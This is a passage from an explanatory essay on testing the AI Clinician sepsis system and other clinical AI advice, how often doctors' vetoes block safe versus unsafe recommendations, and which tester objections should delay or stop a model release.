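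Later trials tested the general direction of the system's advice, but not the system itself. The American CLOVERS trial, with 1,563 adults, found similar outcomes whether doctors relied on fluids or vasopressors (Medical Xpress, 2023). *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 patients to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days. Fluid on the lungs was much less common in the group given less fluid, at 0.6% against 5.0%.

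A general shift towards vasopressors probably doesn't save many lives, although it may avoid one complication. The AI Clinician could still be right about which patients need which treatment, because a change that makes no difference on average can help some patients and harm others. Only a trial of its individual recommendations could show whether it is right.

Follow-up has been slow. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier study in which off-duty doctors saw the system's recommendations for recent patients, and a plan to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units before a large randomised trial. The 2023 registry entry gave a completion date of June that year and now lists the study's status as unknown. These public records do not show that following the AI Clinician saves lives.

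A newer system shows the same pattern as the invented example of the hospital's chat assistant. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated the system's recommendations for 6,928 patients. The recommendations scored better overall than the doctors' decisions, but in two of the four kinds of complex case examined, the advantage was significantly smaller than in other patients and may have reversed. These estimates come from a form of importance sampling and share its weaknesses, but they are a good reason not to deploy a system on the basis of its average score.

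When a trial could kill someone, a departure from expert practice should need supporting evidence at every stage. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies close to what doctors already do, where the records contain enough similar cases to judge them. The policy can then make recommendations that nobody acts on, then give advice that doctors may refuse, and only then be tested in a randomised trial.

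A trial is easiest to justify where experts disagree. In Sivaraman and colleagues' complex cases, doctors without AI advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient, so an unusual recommendation could easily match what another doctor would have ordered. The same argument does not justify withholding treatment from the sickest patients.

### What an expert veto costs

Festor and colleagues, some of whom had built the AI Clinician, measured how well doctors can block bad advice. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors saw dose recommendations that the researchers had written themselves, some safe and some dangerously high or low. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting those where they asked for a second opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

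Whether the doctors' veto is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe advice is. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe, then out of 1,000, the doctors would stop about eight unsafe doses and 287 safe ones, or about 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. If 10% were unsafe, they would stop about three safe doses for each unsafe one. At 1%, the veto is worthwhile only if an unsafe dose does more than 35 times as much harm as losing a safe recommendation. That is very likely for an extreme overdose, since a doctor who rejects a safe recommendation usually gives a reasonable dose anyway. For a hospital text message that includes an apology, the same veto would mostly be a hindrance.

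The doctors may also have been reacting to how unusual the recommendations were. Eye-tracking showed that they looked longer at unsafe recommendations but didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more than they did after safe ones. All the unsafe doses were extreme, so the study can't show whether doctors would notice a subtle error or whether they would reject an extreme dose that happened to be right. Go professionals have since improved by adopting ideas from machine play that broke with their own habits, and a permanent veto in 2016 would have prevented that.

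Experts can do more than accept or reject advice. In an experiment with 228 doctors, Sivaraman and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a system's advice on complex cases, which the system handled badly.

| Condition | Best-rated treatment chosen | If doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
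| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a single recommendation did no worse than with no advice, even though the recommendation was often poor. They may have done better, but the difference could be chance. When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid of doses, and these choices were good far more often than choices further away. Some doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

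A panel of five specialists decided which treatments were best, so this experiment would count a real improvement as an error if specialists disliked it. The experiment still suggests that a yes-or-no veto wastes information. If clerks can edit the new model's summaries, the hospital learns which part they object to and may be able to keep the rest.

### Which objections should stop a release

An expert's objection should carry more weight when other people can check it and when the harm would be hard to undo, and both of these matter more than the expert's seniority.

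| Objection | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The reply gives the wrong date, and the letter confirms it | Stop the release until the team has fixed the fault |
| The reply names the clinic, which the hospital's rules forbid | Stop until the model complies or the hospital changes the rule |
| The change could cause serious harm, and a trial would reveal it only by causing it | Stop until safer evidence answers the objection |
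| Something feels off | Hold the release briefly, collect examples and build a test from them |
| Patients will skim past the apology and miss the date | Run a small trial and count missed appointments |
| I would have worded it differently | Let readers choose blind |

Under the first row, one confirmed error isn't always enough to stop the release, since the old model makes errors too. The release should stop if the new model makes more errors than the old one, or a more dangerous kind. Breaking the unwritten rule about clinic names becomes a reason to stop once a clerk has explained the rule and the hospital has agreed.

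A vague objection should be enough to delay an update until someone has investigated. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals alone is sensible if blocking means this kind of delay. If it meant cancelling the update, any tester with a fixed dislike of it could keep a better model from everyone. The delay needs a deadline, and someone other than the team that trained the model should decide when it ends. If the investigation finds nothing, the update can go to a small group of users while staff watch for the kind of conversation that caused the complaint.

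The team should also record every such complaint and how the update turned out. After a few dozen releases, it would know how often its testers sense a real fault and how often they object to a sound update, and could use those rates instead of guesses like the 80% and 30% above.
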